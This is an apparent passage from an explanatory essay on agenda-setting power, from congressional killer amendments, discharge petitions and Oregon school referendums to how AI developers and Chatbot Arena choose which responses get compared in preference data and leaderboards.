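The Clarence Mitchell Papers' *1957-1960 Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation* records the amendment's rejection in 1957, and Voteview's *86th Congress > House > Vote 136* gives the 1960 tally on it. So school aid failed without the amendment and later passed the House with it, the reverse of what the killer-amendment story would suggest. But the bills and the membership differed between the two years, and three members changing sides would have saved the 1957 bill.

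Mackie puts more weight on what happened in 1957, when legislators who had failed to vote strategically against the desegregation amendment in 1956 did so. He thinks this refutes Riker's second version, in which the same constituents had made such a vote impossible.

It certainly weakens that version, because the constraint can't have been very tight if members escaped it within a year. It may still have been tighter in July 1956, four months before an election, than in 1957, when no House election was due. The change also looks like the one in Eckel and Holt's laboratory committees, where members learned to vote strategically after an agenda had given them a result they disliked.

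The best evidence for Riker comes from outside the voting record. Party leaders had asked southern Democrats in advance how they would vote on the school bill in a straight yes-or-no vote. Lawrence Evans and three colleagues examined these records in 2003 and, according to Finocchiaro and Jenkins, found enough members listed as "yes" or "leaning yes" for the original bill to have passed easily. Finocchiaro and Jenkins consider this strong support for Riker's account. But a member who privately tells party leaders that they lean yes can still vote no in public.

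Clinton and Meirowitz (2003), in *Integrating Voting Theory and Roll Call Analysis*, asked instead whether members expected the defeat. If they did, a vote for the amendment was in effect a vote for no bill, and the two choices should occupy the same place on a map of policies. To draw the map, they used 452 roll-call votes from the three Houses that considered the school bills, comprising about 174,000 individual votes by 583 legislators. One axis roughly captured the usual left-right division, and the other captured civil rights.

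They then compared two models, one that forced "adopt the amendment" and "reject the amended bill" to be the same point and one that let them differ. The second fitted the votes much better, so they found no strong evidence that members had expected the amendment to kill the bill. Republicans came closest to voting as if they had expected it.

This result is evidence against a plot but not against a cycle, because members who voted sincerely, without looking ahead, would have produced exactly the defeat that Riker described. The test also rests on the strong assumptions that members' preferences stayed fixed over the whole period and that the unamended bill was the same policy in 1956 and 1960.

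The three-option story also leaves out the administration's own programme. Before the final vote, the House rejected, by 262 votes to 158, a motion to replace the bill with that programme (Voteview, *84th Congress > House > Vote 123*). Some opponents of the bill may therefore have wanted a different kind of school aid.

The amendment probably did lose the bill its majority in 1956. The whip records are better evidence than the 1957 vote because they concern the 1956 bill and the members who voted on it, whereas the 1957 vote was close and took place in a new House. It is much less clear that anyone planned the result. Powell had an obvious reason to propose the amendment other than killing the bill, and the voting record gives little sign that his opponents supported it in order to defeat the bill.

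If two responses in a preference dataset were never compared, the developer can usually still ask annotators to compare them, whereas historians cannot ask the House of 1956 to vote on the original bill.

### A search for more cases

Riker gave another example from 1902, when a proposed constitutional amendment would have let voters, rather than state legislatures, elect US senators. Senator Chauncey Depew of New York proposed adding federal control over how those elections were run. Southern Democrats who supported direct election would not accept this, because their states were keeping Black citizens from voting. Riker argued that Depew's addition split the supporters and delayed the reform, which the states ratified in 1913.

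We can learn little from such examples about how often the tactic works, because Riker went looking for good ones. Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched more systematically. They define a killer amendment as one where majorities prefer the bill to existing law, the amended bill to the original, and existing law to the amended bill. These majority preferences form a cycle, which can't happen if members' preferences are single-peaked, so Finocchiaro and Jenkins looked for votes that divided members on more than one dimension.

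They began with every House bill from 1953 to 2004 that lost a recorded vote on final passage:

| Test | Bills remaining |
| --- | --- |
| Defeated on final passage | 134 |
| House had first adopted an amendment by recorded vote | 26 |
| Pattern of votes involved the right dimensions | 20 |
| Statistical evidence made a killer amendment at least possible | 8 |
| Debates and press reports also fitted | 5 |

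The Powell amendment was the clearest of the five cases. In another, the House added a restriction on abortion funding to a spending bill in 1983. Republicans mostly opposed the bill anyway, and the restriction drove away liberal Democrats who would otherwise have voted for it. In 1974, conservative Republicans seem to have withdrawn their support for a sugar bill because of amendments to help workers. The sponsors of such amendments may simply have wanted the policies in them.

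Successful killer amendments are rare, with at most five cases in half a century. The count probably misses some of the tactic's influence, because leaders who expect an amendment to wreck a bill may never bring the bill to a vote. The method also can't observe the crucial first preference, for the original bill over existing law. Finocchiaro and Jenkins know of one exception, a bill from the 1870s to compensate the College of William and Mary. The House voted on the original version two months after a race-related amendment had killed it.

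The successful amendments also usually came from a dissatisfied faction of the majority party. They dealt with subjects that constituents cared about and could easily follow, so members found it hard to explain a vote against them. Finocchiaro and Jenkins regard these cases as failures by the majority's leaders to control the agenda. All of them date from before the mid-1980s, when those leaders were becoming stricter about which amendments could reach the floor.

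### Keeping a bill from a vote

Political scientists call the power to keep a matter from a vote negative agenda control. This power doesn't depend on a voting cycle, because an agenda setter who dislikes a bill that would pass can decline to schedule it.

In the House, several people hold this power, most of them from the majority party. *Setting the Agenda*, by Cox and McCubbins, gives examples: a committee chair can refuse to hold hearings on a bill, the committee can decline to send it on, the Rules Committee can refuse to set terms for debating it, and the Speaker can delay it. A majority of the House could in principle overrule each of these decisions, but Cox and McCubbins argue that doing so is usually too burdensome.

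Their theory answers a standard objection to the idea that parties matter. Keith Krehbiel, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that the two parties' efforts to influence members' votes are either negligible or cancel each other out, leaving policy near the views of the median member. Cox and McCubbins reply that leaders don't need to change anyone's vote on a bill. If leaders block every bill that would move policy in a direction the party opposes, members can vote as they like on the rest and the party still benefits, though it does have to win certain procedural votes.

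A common test of this theory uses roll rates. A party is "rolled" when most of its members vote against a bill that passes anyway, and its roll rate is the share of votes on which this happens. In the modern House, the majority party's roll rate on final passage is usually close to zero, and the minority's is much higher. Blocking would produce this pattern, but Krehbiel has objected that a House without any party power could produce it too.

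A small example shows why both can be right. Place policies on a scale from 0 on the left to 100 on the right. Democrats have the majority. The median Democrat is at 20, the median Republican at 80 and the median member of the whole House at 45. Every bill that reaches the floor moves one policy to 45, and each member votes for whichever position is closer. Now take ten existing policies:

| Where the ten policies start | Can Democrats block bills? | Bills that pass | Democrats rolled | Republicans rolled |
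| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread evenly from 5 to 95 | No | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Spread evenly from 5 to 95 | Yes | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All at 55 | No | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the second row, Democrats keep four policies well to the left of the median, even though most of the House would like to move them. In the last row, an earlier, more conservative House has already moved everything to 55, so every new bill moves policy left, Democrats support them all, and nobody has blocked anything. The roll rates are 0% and 100% in both rows. They can't distinguish the two cases because they don't record where the policies started or which bills never reached the floor.

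A change in the House's rules offers better evidence. In the 1880s the minority party could obstruct much of the House's business. Speaker Thomas Reed, who wanted "one party govern and the other party watch", pushed through new rules in 1890. The House later abandoned them, then restored them in 1894. Wikisum's *Cox and McCubbins. 2004. Setting the agenda*, an archived set of graduate students' notes, summarises which way bills on final passage moved policy between 1877 and 1998. The share that moved it towards the majority party rose abruptly when the House adopted the rules and again when it restored them, and was typically above 80% from then on.

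A favourable set of starting policies is unlikely to have produced, by chance, two jumps just when the rules changed. But majorities don't adopt rules at random. A party that expects to agree on a large programme has more reason to adopt rules that prevent obstruction, so some of the change may be due to the programme rather than the rules.

Carson, Monroe and Robinson compared how often individual members were rolled before and after the 1994 election, which gave Republicans control of the House after forty years. Their results support the idea that the majority party influences the agenda. They also found that the new Republican leaders behaved much like the Democrats they had replaced, so the pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to one party. But the election also moved the House's median to the right, which by itself would have led to more bills that Democrats disliked, as in the last row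 of the table. Comparing individual members therefore doesn't fully answer Krehbiel.

Votes are a poor guide to what leaders did. Evans (2011) points out in *Growing the Vote* that a party-line vote could result from pressure by leaders, but also from the voters each party represents, lobbying, the White House or the members' own convictions. He instead uses whip counts, which are private polls like the one leaders took on the school bill, because they show where members stood before anyone tried to persuade them.

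Whip counts also show how a real setter learns what members want, which the theorems assume she already knows. The majority's leaders polled their members on about nine questions a year between 1955 and 1972, and on about 55 a year from 1995 to 2002. Even with the advantages of office, leaders have to keep asking members what they want. They also poll mainly their own party, so they know much less about what the other party's members want.

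Control of amendments has become much tighter since Powell's time. House Rules Committee Democrats (2025) count more than 6,000 amendments that the Rules Committee blocked under Speaker Mike Johnson, about seven in ten of those submitted. The committee blocked most amendments from Johnson's own party and nearly two thirds of the bipartisan ones. The report is partisan, and its count doesn't show how often blocking an amendment changed a result. Many of the amendments would have lost, and members sometimes submit amendments they know have no chance so they can tell voters they tried.

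Blocking a bill resembles leaving a response out of the candidate set, the one form of control that neither Nash learning nor majority labels could prevent, though members of Congress, unlike annotators, know what has been left out.

### When members force a vote

If 218 of the House's 435 members sign a discharge petition, they can bring a bill to the floor against the leaders' wishes. In theory, this should end negative agenda control, because leaders could never block a bill that a majority wanted. Cox and McCubbins treat that argument as a theoretical benchmark rather than a realistic description.

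Members used the procedure with unusual success in 2025 and early 2026. The best-known petition concerned a bill requiring the Justice Department to release its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who died in jail in 2019. The petition, which Speaker Johnson opposed, opened for signatures in early September 2025. Every Democrat and four Republicans signed it. The 218th signature came on 12 November, from a Democrat who had just been sworn in after waiting seven weeks. Six days later the House passed the bill 427 to 1. The Senate agreed to it without a recorded vote, and President Trump signed it.

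Only four Republicans had been willing to sign, but more than 200 voted yes. Trump had opposed the bill until two days before the vote, when he told Republicans to support it. The leaders had apparently been blocking something that almost the entire House supported, but the tally doesn't show how many Republicans supported it before they had to vote. Many may have wanted the files released all along and been afraid to say so. Others may have preferred no vote at all, and voted yes only to avoid being on record against release.

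Two closer votes are better evidence of blocked majorities. In December 2025, after another petition reached 218 signatures, the House voted 231 to 195 to restore collective bargaining rights for many federal workers. In January 2026, also after a petition, it voted 230 to 196 to extend expired health insurance subsidies for three years. Around twenty Republicans joined the Democrats each time. The majorities were narrow and Republican leaders opposed both bills, so the results are harder to explain as members rushing to join the winning side.

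Leaders had kept both bills from a vote, though the House could pass them. The episodes also show a limit on leaders' power, because when their party's majority is small, a few determined members can force a vote against their wishes. Both bills still needed to pass the Senate, however. Petitions that fall just short of 218 signatures are harder to interpret, because some of those bills would lose a vote, while others have majority support but some supporters are afraid to sign.

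### School budgets in Oregon

Voters in a referendum rarely have anything like a discharge petition. In Oregon, school boards proposed the budget and voters could only accept or reject it. This made the state a good place for Romer and Rosenthal to test their model, in which a setter makes one offer and voters get a bad default if they reject it.

Each district had a tax base, the legal limit on the property tax it could collect without voters' approval, which could grow by 6% a year. The tax bases were set long ago and differed widely between districts, often for reasons that had little to do with what schools now cost. If voters refused to approve more, some districts could still pay for something close to a normal school year, while others would have so little that their schools would have to close.

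This variation makes the test possible. If voters get the median voter's favourite budget, the default shouldn't affect spending, but if the board exploits a bad default, districts with lower defaults should spend more than otherwise similar ones. Romer and Rosenthal found that spending in Oregon fitted the setter model better than the median-voter model.

Such a pattern could have other explanations. Voters could approve a new, higher tax base, so a low base was partly their own choice. A district might have kept its low base because residents liked having a say every year, and those residents might also have had unusual views about schools. A comparison between districts can adjust for income and the number of pupils, but not easily for such views.

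The boards also had less power than the model gives them, because they could hold another vote after a defeat. In the earlier example, the board got $160 million from a middle voter who wanted $100 million. If that voter expects the board to come back with $120 million after a defeat, he will reject the first offer. With repeated votes, the board is closer to bargaining with voters than threatening them, and boards that misjudged the voters did lose.

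A change in the law helps separate these explanations. After several districts had closed their schools for lack of money, Oregon's voters approved a "safety net" in 1987. A district that lost its referendum could now keep the previous year's tax level, which raised the default most where it had been lowest. Residents' tastes presumably didn't change overnight, so Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal's finding that a higher default sharply weakened the boards' threat is better evidence than a comparison of districts in a single year. In 1990, however, voters capped property taxes and made the state pay for much more of the schools' costs, so later budgets reflect several changes at once.

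The Oregon evidence is stronger than most evidence about Congress, mainly because the default was written down, so researchers knew what would happen if voters said no. They could also compare many districts voting under the same rules, whereas the Powell case involved only one House and one bill.

### A compromise that came first

The order of votes can also matter when everyone agrees on what the options are. On 20 June 1991, after reunification, Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, decided whether parliament and government should stay in Bonn or move to Berlin. It first voted on a compromise proposed by a group of members, which would have put parliament in Berlin and the government in Bonn, and rejected it by 489 to 147. It also rejected a motion that the two should be in the same city. It then chose Berlin over Bonn by 338 votes to 320.

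The first two results look odd because the Bundestag rejected both separating the institutions and keeping them together. This may be because members were thinking about the vote still to come.

Suppose 45% of members had ranked Berlin first, the compromise second and Bonn last, another 45% had the opposite ranking, and 10% liked the compromise best. The compromise would have been the Condorcet winner, beating either city by 55 to 45. But if members vote on it first and both camps expect to win the final vote, both will reject it, and it will get only 10%. If members vote on it last, the camp that has just lost will support it over the other city, and it will win.

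The final margin was 18 votes, so both camps could reasonably have hoped to win. Many members may have liked the compromise but voted against it because they still hoped to get their preferred city, or most may have thought that dividing the capital was a terrible idea. The published votes fit both explanations equally well, because a no vote doesn't show whether the member would have chosen the compromise over Berlin, or over Bonn. The members who arranged the order of the votes also had views about the capital, so the order was not independent of the result it may have influenced.

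### How common are cycles?

In theory, much of the setter's power comes from cycles, which Riker believed were almost everywhere but usually hidden. According to Kurrild-Klitgaard's *Empirical social choice* (2014), Riker relied on calculations that treat every possible ranking as equally likely, which makes a cycle almost certain when there are many options. Later researchers allowed for voters who resemble one another or are indifferent between some options, and found that cycles could become rather rare.

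To find out which is right, we need to know how people would vote on every pair of options, which elections and legislatures seldom reveal. Romania's 2009 presidential election came unusually close to providing this information, because pollsters had asked voters about several head-to-head contests. Eleven candidates stood in the first round. The top two, Traian Băsescu and Mircea Geoană, went on to a run-off, which Băsescu won by 50.33% to 49.66%.

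Kurrild-Klitgaard describes an analysis of the polls by Warren Smith, who concluded that there was almost certainly a cycle. Băsescu beat Geoană, Geoană would have beaten Crin Antonescu, and Antonescu, who had not reached the run-off, would have beaten Băsescu. Each possible run-off would have had a different winner, who would have lost to the candidate left out. The voters themselves picked the final pair in the first round, but the effect on the result is the same as if an agenda setter had picked it.

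Smith found a second cycle of the same form, with Sorin Oprescu in Antonescu's place. Both cycles depend on Băsescu's win over Geoană, by less than one percentage point in an election with allegations of fraud. According to the polls, Geoană would have beaten Antonescu and Oprescu. If a majority actually preferred him to Băsescu too, he would have beaten all three and there would be no cycle.

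## Who chooses comparisons in deployed AI systems

Congress publishes its rules and recorded votes, so researchers can at least argue about how an agenda affected the outcome. AI developers publish much less about the comparisons used to train their chatbots. Some of the fullest accounts date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

### Two datasets from 2022

Customers wrote most of the prompts for InstructGPT, but OpenAI's labelers had to write the first ones, because customers rarely gave the company's earlier models instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked the labelers for tasks of any kind, for instructions with worked examples, and for prompts based on what people on OpenAI's waiting list hoped to do. The customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, not from finished products. Labelers could rank only responses written by OpenAI's models, though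 they wrote example answers themselves in a separate task.

Anthropic let its workers talk with a model about anything they liked, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). At each turn they saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A worker's choices therefore affected which comparisons came next. A few people had much of this influence at an early stage, when roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data.

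Anthropic's models wrote both responses in each comparison. For about 54,000 comparisons, a language model usually wrote 16 candidates, and a preference model trained on the first batch of data picked the best to show workers. If that preference model scored some kind of response too low, workers would rarely have seen that kind again and would have had little chance to correct the mistake. This is a reason to think the screening had power, but it doesn't show that the screening changed the result.

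Another decision probably did change the result. Anthropic asked workers to pick the *more* harmful response when testing for harmful behaviour, but the better response when testing for helpfulness. So the helpful conversations tended to improve as they went on, and the harmful ones got worse. The researchers came to believe this had made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised other developers to have workers pick the better response in both cases.

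A developer can reverse the labels to learn which response was less harmful, so the labels weren't the problem. But the instruction also changed the later comparisons. A conversation that keeps following the worse reply seldom reaches a good one, so the data would have contained few examples of handling a dangerous request well. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic had no second model to compare because, at that point, it had only planned to collect data with the opposite instruction.

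Anthropic also decided how much of each kind of data to collect. The three batches contained 118,000 comparisons about helpfulness and 44,000 about harm, with none about harm in the last batch. The company dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed the weakest possible preference, which removed many near-ties.

### AI judges and written criteria

Later in 2022, Anthropic stopped relying on people for the harmlessness comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a method in which people still compared responses for helpfulness, but an AI model judged harmlessness using a list of written principles.

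Some well-documented recent pipelines, including those behind Olmo 3 and LLM-jp-4, use no human comparisons at the corresponding stage. In both cases, the developer chose the prompts and the models that wrote the responses. Labeling with an AI judge costs less, but someone still has to choose which responses it compares.

Written criteria change what the chooser controls. Suppose a judge gives each response points for accuracy, brevity and citing sources, without looking at the other responses. Rankings based on these scores can't form a cycle, and comparing one pair more often than another doesn't change the scores. But whoever writes the criteria decides how many points brevity earns. If long, well-sourced answers score too low, choosing different pairs won't fix that.

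AI models also help write the criteria. OpenAI used models such as GPT-5 to draft prompts and grading criteria for testing whether its chatbots follow the company's rules. At least one researcher reviewed each prompt, and researchers checked the criteria against responses that people had labelled as compliant or not. These materials are for evaluation, so we can't infer from them what OpenAI uses in training.

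When an AI judge does compare responses, the choice of opponent can affect the result. A common method compares every model with a single "anchor" model instead of with all the others. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) measures how well the resulting rankings match a human ranking. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the anchor, the rank correlation was 0.543, so about 77% of pairs of models were in the same order as in the human ranking. With Athene V2 Chat as the anchor, it was 0.429, or about 71%. As the title suggests, a mediocre anchor works best, presumably because an anchor that almost every model beats reveals little about how those models rank against each other.

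The public does not know how much of the training data for the leading commercial models still comes from people. OpenAI withheld details of how it built its dataset from its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Knowing only that a company uses "human feedback" would not be enough to work out whether a different choice of comparisons would have changed a reward model. An outsider would also need to know which models wrote the responses, how often each pair appeared, and which records the developer discarded and why. Without those facts, an outsider can tell that the developer had discretion, but not how that discretion affected the reward model.

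### How Chatbot Arena picks a pair

The best-observed case is Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a public leaderboard that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt, and Arena chooses two anonymous models to answer it. The visitor votes for one, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns the models' names. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to give each chatbot a single score.

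The 2024 design uses active query selection. The chance of picking a pair is proportional to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about its win rate. If $\sigma$ measures how variable the estimate is and the pair has $n$ votes already, that reduction is

$$\sigma\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}\right)$$

A pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up next as a pair with 400 votes and the same $\sigma$.

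Showing some pairs more often than others could by itself shift the scores from a misspecified statistical model. Chiang and colleagues therefore divide each vote's weight by the probability of picking that pair, so a vote on a pair that is eight times as likely to appear counts one eighth as much. The scores then estimate what Arena would have found if it had shown every pair equally often. This corrects for the effect of comparison frequencies, provided that every pair gets some votes.

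Even when every pair is weighted equally, the ranking still depends on which models are included. Adding a few weak chatbots could push a Condorcet winner out of first place, as extra copies of C did to A in the earlier example. Arena still counts battles against models that no longer appear on the leaderboard, so the pool of opponents is larger than the list visitors see.

Arena has also chosen pairs for reasons unrelated to statistics. In its reply to critics, Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. This is understandable, because people who kept getting poor answers might stop visiting, but it also gives the companies with the best models the most votes and prompts.

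### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and had complained that Arena showed one of them too rarely.

They found large differences in how often models appeared. For each company, they looked for the model and day with the highest share of battles:

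| Company | Highest share of a day's battles |
| --- | --- |
| Google, OpenAI | 34% |
| xAI | 22.0% |
| Meta | 17.9% |
| Reka | 3.3% |

These figures come from a sample of about 5,800 battles from early 2025, probably only around a hundred a day. Taking the highest of many noisy daily figures exaggerates them somewhat, but chance can't explain a tenfold difference.

Singh and colleagues also found that companies were testing unreleased models under false names and could choose which one to publish. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 such models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

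Private testing can raise a score through luck alone. Every score has some random error, so the highest of many scores is probably too high. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

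Arena disputed much of this:

| Question | Singh and colleagues | Arena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can test privately? | In practice, a few favoured companies | Any developer, if there is capacity |
| What share of the data goes to open models? | 8.9% to fully open-source models, 29.7% to open-weight ones | 40.9% to open models of both kinds |
| Do the identical copies show a problem? | Yes, a company could publish the higher score | No, the gap is within the normal margin of error |
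| How much can private testing add? | About 50 or 100 points in simulations | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero |

Some of the disagreement arises because Arena was objecting to a version of the claim that left out open-weight models. These models are free to download, but their developers usually keep the training data and code private. The two shares that Singh and colleagues give add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

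Both sides can also be right about the identical copies. Each score has a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap between them is unsurprising. Because chance can produce a gap this large, a company gains by publishing only the higher score.

The size of the gain is harder to settle. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports its simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. By a rough calculation, if a company tests 27 equally good models and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. On the usual scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the time. That lead is small, but it can move a model up several places when scores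 are close together.

Arena is right that this luck fades as new votes arrive, but it may fade slowly. If Arena keeps a model's 2,000 votes from before its release, 2,000 new votes will only halve the lucky margin.

Private testing also brings a lasting gain, because a company that tests 27 different models can find the one that Arena's visitors actually like best. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will end up with models that suit Arena's visitors but not other users.

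The Llama 4 release shows how a company's choice of which model to enter can affect a leaderboard. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that one company reached second place with a public entry after 27 private tests. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta's entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", which differed from the version people could download. Arena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and changed its policies. This is clearer evidence of an effect than the count of private tests, because the company's choice put a model near the top that most people couldn't use. However, that choice was separate from the operator's choice of which pairs to compare.

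### What unequal sampling does

If Arena weights the votes properly, appearing more often makes a model's score more precise but doesn't raise its expected value. It also gives more data to a company that runs its own model, because the company sees every prompt that visitors send to the model.

To estimate how much those data help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, in which an AI judge compares models' answers to 500 Arena prompts. The win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mix. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

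Arena objected that ArenaHard isn't Arena and has no human voters. That is a fair objection to any claim about leaderboard rankings. The experiment still gives some reason to think that access to the prompts is valuable, though it can't show how much any company gained from that access.

Arena also decides which models to retire. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, while Arena's public list of retired models included only 47. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones. In a simulation with four models, visitors' prompts gradually shifted from one kind of task to another. Removing one model halfway through changed the order of all four, because its old results no longer matched what visitors were asking. The simulation shows that retiring a model could change a ranking, but not that it changed Arena's.

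### New rules and new tests

Arena has changed several rules since the dispute. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an improved weighting scheme from July 2025, which counts battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. This change widened the margins of error and produced more ties. Since September 2025, models that Arena tested before release have carried a "preliminary" tag until enough new votes arrive.

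A change Arena made in 2026 provided unusually direct evidence that the setting of a comparison affects votes. In March, it began turning 10% of ordinary single-model chats into battles between two randomly picked models, and in May it began counting those votes. Visitors favoured the response on the left, and also models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its statistical model. This correction should work well if the biases are about equally strong for every model, and less well if some companies benefit more than others.

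Other changes had little effect. Arena already discarded about 10% of votes because they came from very common prompts, and removed conversations in which visitors tried to identify the model they were talking to. When it applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings hardly changed.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) also used Arena's published votes, 1.8 million of them, to test whether one score per model accurately predicts which model wins. It found that it doesn't, especially for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive battles, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. In general, when the scores predict that one version of a model will beat another 70% of the time, it actually wins about 76% of the time. Visitors seem to notice the few details on which near-copies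 differ, contrary to Xing's theory that people overlook small differences.

The Bradley–Terry model is misspecified on these data, so comparison frequencies can affect the ranking. But when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the misspecification, the order of the leaderboard barely changed. This is some of the best evidence that a real misspecification can be too small to give whoever chooses the comparisons much control over a ranking. However, Bakshi and colleagues didn't test what would happen if Arena changed the mix of models or the frequency of each pair, and they note that their results may not carry over to reward models, which score individual responses.

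The top of a ranking can be more fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the first-placed model in one Arena dataset. Both models were versions of GPT-4 and almost tied, so the change would have mattered little to users. The researchers also had to search the recorded votes to find the two that would change the result, which someone who only picks the pairs can't do.

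*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem that no choice of pairs can solve. Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order A, B, C, D, E, F and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Every comparison splits 60–40, so the leaderboard's top three are A, B and C, which 40% of users like least. A different population, in which everyone's favourite is A, B or C, could produce the same win rates. If each visitor judges only one pair, the votes from the two populations look identical.

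Their proposed test is that no model outside the top $k$ should be preferred to all of the top $k$ by more than $1/k$ of users. The first population fails it at $k=3$, because 40% prefer F to A, B and C. The standard ranking could also fail in experiments based on Arena's data. Their alternative method asks each user about several pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly in proportion to $k$. The number of questions the chooser asks each person therefore limits whose preferences the result can represent.

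Arena's business could also influence its choices. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the company's value at $3.1 billion in October 2026 and its annualised revenue at $100 million in June. Since September 2025, Arena has sold detailed evaluations to customers including AI developers that it also ranks. This creates a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that Arena has favoured a customer.

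Arena has also begun to rank models without asking anyone to compare two responses. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, uses signals from people's sessions with AI agents, such as whether the user downloads a file or expresses disapproval. For some of these signals, an AI judge decides what counts as a failure. In October, Arena changed how it detects and scores failed computer commands, which was enough to move many models up or down on that measure without changing which models were compared.

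### Asking the public

Some developers have asked members of the public how chatbots should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted on short statements of principle and could submit their own for others to vote on. Anthropic then trained a model on principles drawn from the results. The organisers could influence the list because they wrote the opening statements and screened the submissions, but participants could still add ideas the organisers had missed.

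OpenAI's exercise in 2025 gave participants less control over the options. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each and explained their choices. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the rankings with the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models. A follow-up from Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, describes the materials in more detail:

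| Part of the exercise | Who supplied it | What participants could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | OpenAI, using invented users | Nothing |
| Four responses per prompt | OpenAI's models | Nothing |
| Criteria for a good response | OpenAI, six per prompt | Their own criteria, which other participants didn't see |
| Changes to the rules | OpenAI's researchers and an AI model, then internal review | Reasons and ratings, but no vote on the final wording |

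OpenAI tried to offer real variety. A model wrote out different opinions about the ideal answer, and then a model wrote responses to match them. The two accounts differ on the last step. In the 2025 account, participants saw three of these responses and one ordinary response from GPT-4o. In the 2026 account, OpenAI picked four at random from those it had generated. This difference matters because a random draw can leave out an opinion that a planned set would include.

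OpenAI had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% depends partly on what OpenAI showed participants. If one of the four responses is obviously bad, almost everyone will agree with the rules about it, but four reasonable responses would probably produce less agreement. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected shaped the feedback.

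The method for combining people's criteria also favors those that more people rated. Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people rate one of OpenAI's criteria at 5 out of 10 on average, it counts for 10 points. A participant's own criterion has only one rater, so a 5 counts for 5 points. This is a reasonable precaution against giving one person's idea too much weight, but nobody else had the chance to support that idea.

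A second, shorter list, though, keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt and favours those with the highest average ratings. That could help the participants' own criteria, because people presumably rate their own ideas highly, while disagreement lowers the average for a shared criterion. So it isn't clear which side gains overall.

Hitzig and colleagues later tested the criteria on 140 of the prompts, with new responses and some new participants. The response with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. That suggests the criteria reflect some of what people prefer, but these prompts also came from OpenAI's original set.

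OpenAI adopted some of the changes that came out of the exercise, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It therefore had discretion over both what people ranked and what it did with their answers. Its use of the answers is easier to trace, because OpenAI can say which proposals it turned down. To measure the effect of choosing what people ranked, it would have needed another group of participants to rank responses to prompts that somebody else had chosen.
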